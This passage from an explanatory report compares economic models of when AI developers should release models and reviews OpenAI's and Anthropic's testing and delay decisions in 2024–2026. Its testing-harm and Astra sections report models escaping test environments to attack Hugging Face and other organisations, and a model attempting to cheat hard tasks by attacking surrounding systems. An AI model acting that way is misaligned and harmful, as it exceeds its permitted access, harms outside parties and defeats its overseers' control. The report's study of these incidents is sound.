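Secrecy has the opposite effect. If firms can see a rival's progress only when it deploys a new AI model, a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead before the other can react. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, pacing breaks down if the cheating firm can raise its profit by more than about 84% before it is caught. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could detect cheating sooner. But at hazards below the lower threshold, openness alone would not help, because the firms would race anyway.

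In the earlier *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops can never restart and that only further progress is dangerous, so all the risk is what Gan calls step hazard. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither continues once the hazard outweighs the proportional gain in profit from further progress. For example, if a month of development raises a firm's profit by 5% whatever its rival has built, and the hazard rises over time, the firms stop when the hazard reaches 5% a month. They accept this very high risk to everyone else because they count only their own lost profits.

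Both firms may race until a disaster occurs if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, or if each has too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop. Better information usually helps, as it did in the noisy release game, but it can do harm at intermediate levels of trust. Each firm may then prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, and faster detection reduces the downside of waiting.

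Both of these models allow firms to react to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh contrast them with *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, which models a race where each developer makes a single, final choice. Each developer is tempted to give up some safety for a better chance of finishing first. In such a game, neither can promise to slow down if the other does, so better monitoring has no effect.

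### The cost of delay for people alive today

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) measures the harm from delay in lives instead of profit. He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and a safe superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. Waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe, but some people die before they can benefit.

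A simplified version, which is not Bostrom's own, makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a share μ of the people alive today die each year, safety work lowers the catastrophe probability p at the rate b a year, and survivors live so long after launch that the years before it hardly count. The value of launching in year T is then proportional to

exp(−μT)·(1 − p).

Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as bp exceeds μ(1 − p). The best launch therefore comes when the catastrophe probability has fallen to

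p = μ/(b + μ).

With μ at 1% and b at 10% a year, the probability of catastrophe accepted at launch is 9%. It falls to 1% if safety work is ten times as fast, and rises to 91% if b is only 0.1% a year, because waiting then saves almost nobody. As in the release-time rule, this probability does not depend on the initial risk, which affects only the length of the wait.

Bostrom's models also include quality of life, discounting of the future and the diminishing value of extra years. He concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the wait further. For many parameter settings, he recommends moving quickly to the required capability, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

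Gan's scenario favours the opposite order. In his model, a month's pause lowers cumulative hazard by roughly

(learning rate) × (hazard still ahead) − (state hazard of the current AI model).

Gan credits earlier versions of this comparison to Bostrom and to Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). At the start of the scenario, with safety research at its usual share of compute, the saving is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. The saving falls as development continues and becomes negative after month 15.9, when the current AI model is already dangerous and little of the remaining hazard is avoidable.

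The two recommendations rest on different assumptions about safety research. Gan's main scenario assumes that safety research is equally productive at every stage and that none of its findings become outdated. The best time for a 12-month pause is then at the start, where it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time is month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at the start, so in this example the date matters much less than whether the laboratory pauses at all.

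The main objection to Bostrom's conclusion is that his models count only people who already exist. The models include the years those people would lose to extinction, but not the loss of all future generations. In an online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set aside the question of how to minimise the risk of extinction and that a final judgment would have to consider other factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström interprets Bostrom as mostly in favour of speed and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

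Even without future generations, the result depends on survivors living very long lives. A gamble with a 97% chance of death raises the life expectancy of a person with 40 years left only if survivors can expect to live more than 1,300 years. Binder considers what would be rational for humanity, finds that risks of a few percent could be acceptable, and warns that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger ones.

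### Learning about harms from use

Delay provides information only if someone can learn while waiting. Gans (2025) places *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* in a group of economic studies in which society learns about a technology's harms while adopting it. In these studies, delay means losing the benefits of earlier adoption, and the main issue is how society learns. Rival developers are less central.

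The evidence rule described earlier assumes that a week of testing reveals as much as 100 weeks of use. For harms that appear only when many people use the AI model, the true number is close to zero instead of 100. If such harms exist, waiting still costs w a week, but the developer learns almost nothing about them. A small release that the developer can withdraw would be more useful, because it would expose the problem while few people were affected.

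This argument is strongest for harms that are common and reversible. In the evidence example, a hundred weeks of full use would have only a 9% chance of revealing the problem, and the first observation would be the disaster itself. The developer has to learn about that kind of failure before release or from less serious warning signs.

### Comparison with the release-time rule

Like the repair rule, the newer models compare the benefit of waiting with its cost, but they measure the two sides differently.

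| Model | What time buys | What delay costs | What the rival does | Main driver of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair rule | a lower hazard, at rate b | w a week | nothing | w compared with the harm the developer bears |
| Gan | safety knowledge | services to customers | sets a deadline | productivity of safety research |
| Landolt and colleagues | patches before attackers catch up | a fixed amount a week | no rival developer, but attackers respond | the capability gap between defenders and attackers |
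| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing | time for safety research to catch up | growth in profit | races or slows down | hazard compared with the growth given up |
| Fudenberg and Koh, stopping | no further risk once both stop | growth in profit | stops or continues | speed of detection and trust |
| Bostrom, simplified above | a lower chance of catastrophe | lives lost while waiting | nothing | speed of safety work compared with the death rate |

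Gan's learning rate is the closest match to b. His fastest rate, 0.236 a month, is about 0.054 a week, roughly half the 0.1 assumed in the repair example. In the repair rule b affects the best release date, while in Gan's model a low enough learning rate makes the regulator's promises impossible to keep. More money cannot solve this, because the laboratory is already using all its compute for safety.

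The delay cost w carries over almost unchanged to Landolt and colleagues' model. Gan replaces it with a limit on delay and reports the loss to customers separately, so his minimum time would not change if a month of delay cost the laboratory ten times as much. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the delay cost becomes the profit growth that a firm gives up, and an agreement between rivals can reduce this loss. The repair rule has no counterpart to such an agreement, since it depends only on the developer's own choices.

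The models also differ in how they treat s, the developer's share of the harm. Fudenberg and Koh's firms lose their profits in a disaster but ignore everyone else's losses, so they accept more risk than society would. They would slow down more readily if they counted some of those losses. In Gan's model, a regulator imposes the ceiling, so s does not enter the calculation, but the laboratory may have a strong reason to evade the rule.

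Landolt and colleagues assume that the developer values defenders' welfare in full, as if s were 1. If it counted only a tenth of that welfare, the 24-week window would be worth about 0.35 to the developer and cost it 1.2, so it would choose a shorter window or release the AI model to everyone at once.

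## AI developers' release decisions, 2024 to 2026

In most of the models, a developer tests for less time if it has a close rival or would pay for little of the harm it causes. AI developers do not publish their delay costs or failure hazards, so outsiders cannot directly check a release-time rule against the developers' decisions. They can make a rougher check using reported testing times, written policies and the delays of 2026.

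### Reported testing times

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, evaluators had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer language models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests with fewer resources.

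In the repair example, with b at 0.1 a week, 26 weeks of testing and repair remove 93% of the reachable hazard, and one week removes 10%. A developer following the repair rule would cut testing from 26 weeks to one if its delay cost rose twelvefold. It could make the same cut without losing safety if it had learned to find and repair failures 26 times as fast.

Faster testing is a plausible part of the explanation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's safety policy of the same month uses automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews. In the ARES experiment, a full round of automated testing and repair took only hours, although on a very small model. But City AM reported that some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons, which automation would not explain.

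Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives external reviewers 30 days to comment on each Risk Report, which covers all the company's public models and appears every three to six months. Anthropic can release a new model without waiting for the next report. The policy requires a full external review only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and the report's public version leaves out important information.

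### Policies that depend on rivals

Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the change to its requirements and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

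The repair rule gives a possible reason for such a clause. If a rival's product already lets attackers do half the harm that a new AI model would make possible, releasing the new model adds only the other half. This halves D and makes the best release date in the example seven weeks earlier. But every developer can reason this way, so one unsafe release could help justify the next. OpenAI's conditions limit that effect, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

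Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026. The earlier policy included a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

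The new commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, these are models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. They also depend on what rivals are doing:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
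| All competitors with such models can show that they contain the risk | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from what the policy leaves out. Anthropic has since added that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in other cases too, without committing to do so.

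In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the last row is the case that hurts the firm, because it would be slowing down alone. The second row resembles a promise to pace if others do, which works only if firms can see one another's safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often be unable to tell which situation it is in.

The old pledge also had weaknesses. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic argued the pledge gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic could also revise the policy at any time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose author takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that earlier versions explicitly allowed revision if other developers did not make similar commitments.

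### Harm during testing

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, two OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The two were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had made both less likely to refuse cyberattack requests. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests (ARY News, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, 2026). Meta reported a similar case in August (MacRumors, 2026).

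These incidents show that ρ, the danger of a week of testing compared with a week of use, is not always negligible. Postponing a release does not prevent such harm if the tests continue unchanged. OpenAI therefore paused some of the tests and training as well. It also isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its automated monitoring (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

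The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. Even if that raised the whole weekly cost of waiting by 20%, the best testing period in the repair example would shorten by less than two weeks. If the new precautions reduced ρ from 5 to 1, it would lengthen by about six weeks, because each week of testing would do less harm.

### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. A model can reach this level by, for example, finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and writing working exploits for them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its policy required.

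After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough. OpenAI released the model two days later.

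The release came 27 days after the August 7 announcement, but the delay may have been longer or shorter because the planned release date was not public. An OpenAI spokesperson said only that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). The release was also partial. A small group of testers, including the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, got the full cybersecurity capabilities first, so everyone else waited longer for them.

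OpenAI presented the hold as lasting until a condition was met, with no fixed end date. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, as saying that work would wait "as long as it takes to get there". Like Yamada and Osaki's reliability requirement, such a condition becomes more tempting to relax as delay gets more expensive. OpenAI both set the condition and decided when Astra had met it.

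In published tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with an 8.5% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on classifiers that block harmful requests and on tighter limits for risky accounts.

In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Even if a model made no attempt in 100 runs, its true rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its report on the model's safety tests, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with a similar warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

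OpenAI slowed down without a matching promise from Anthropic, its main rival. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. In the pacing model, a leading firm would also slow down alone if the hazard of disaster were high enough.

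Public pressure could have had the same effect. More than 1,000 technology workers had signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown, and a US senator had written to the companies asking them to stop, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. The test results, the July attack and this pressure came within a few weeks of one another, so the Astra case cannot show which mattered most.

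OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models later in September, despite what OpenAI described as competitive losses. By November 23, OpenAI was rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to paying ChatGPT users, MacRumors reported.

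### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about 17 weeks, from February to June 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). The length of the hold was between the 12-week and 24-week windows that Landolt and colleagues calculated for Mythos. Those windows assume that defenders have access throughout, but Project Glasswing gave defenders early access for only part of the hold.

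On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training) from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no specific incident caused it. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions), and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

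Anthropic cannot use these weeks to test the new model, because it does not exist yet. The delay is closer to the first stage of Gan's learn-then-replay plan, in which a laboratory builds up safety knowledge before making its AI more capable. At the learning rates in Gan's scenario, six weeks of safety research would lower the hazard of later models by 11% with the usual share of compute, or by 28% with all of the compute, but Gan's plan needs 7.5 to 12 months of learning. The release may slip by less than six weeks if later stages of training go faster than planned.

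Amodei called six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, losing six weeks of work would mean losing about as much progress as losing 12 weeks would have the year before.

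Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. This shows how quickly a company can release new products while a rival waits, though it does not mean Google tested too little, since its models may have needed fewer new safeguards.

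### Does rivalry shorten testing?

The reported periods are hard to compare because they measure different things:

| Case | Reported length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | six months | evaluators' time for safety tests |
| Newer OpenAI models, 2025 | days | evaluators' time for safety tests |
| Mythos, 2026 | about four months | hold before wider release |
| Astra, 2026 | 27 days | announcement of the slowdown to release |
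| Next Claude model | at least six weeks | later start of pretraining |

Only the first two rows measure the same thing, and both come from the Financial Times report. They fit the view that rivalry shortens testing, but they cover only one company, whose testing methods changed at the same time as its competition. None of the figures shows how long an outside evaluator such as METR had with a finished model.

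The three delays of 2026 show that competition does not always prevent a developer from waiting. But all three were short enough to fit within a lead of a few months, so they do not show what a developer would do if making a model safe took longer than its lead. The release game predicts the most pressure to release in that case, and Anthropic's written policy for it allows the company to stop waiting once its lead is gone.

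Companies have more reason to announce a delay than to announce that they cut a test short, so the public cases probably make developers look more cautious than they are. Leaks probably have the opposite effect, because they are more likely to come from staff who think testing is inadequate. Some failures during tests may also go unnoticed. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack about a week after it happened, and Hugging Face was the first to disclose it.

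Developers also report their own delays. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic could see the original November date for pretraining or check when the work begins. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, though outsiders cannot verify its length or purpose.

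The purpose matters because a company may sometimes lose little by waiting. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. A company that cannot serve more customers loses less by postponing its next product, so w is lower than it seems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

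Share prices do not show the cost either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but this does not show that investors saw no harm in the delay. They could already have read about it in the prospectus, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because the stock was joining several of MSCI's global indexes.

Both companies now want rules that would apply to their rivals too. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants US law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In the pacing model, a firm loses less by waiting under such a rule because its rivals must wait too. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the plan depends on trustworthy regulators and would let established laboratories write rules that keep competitors out.
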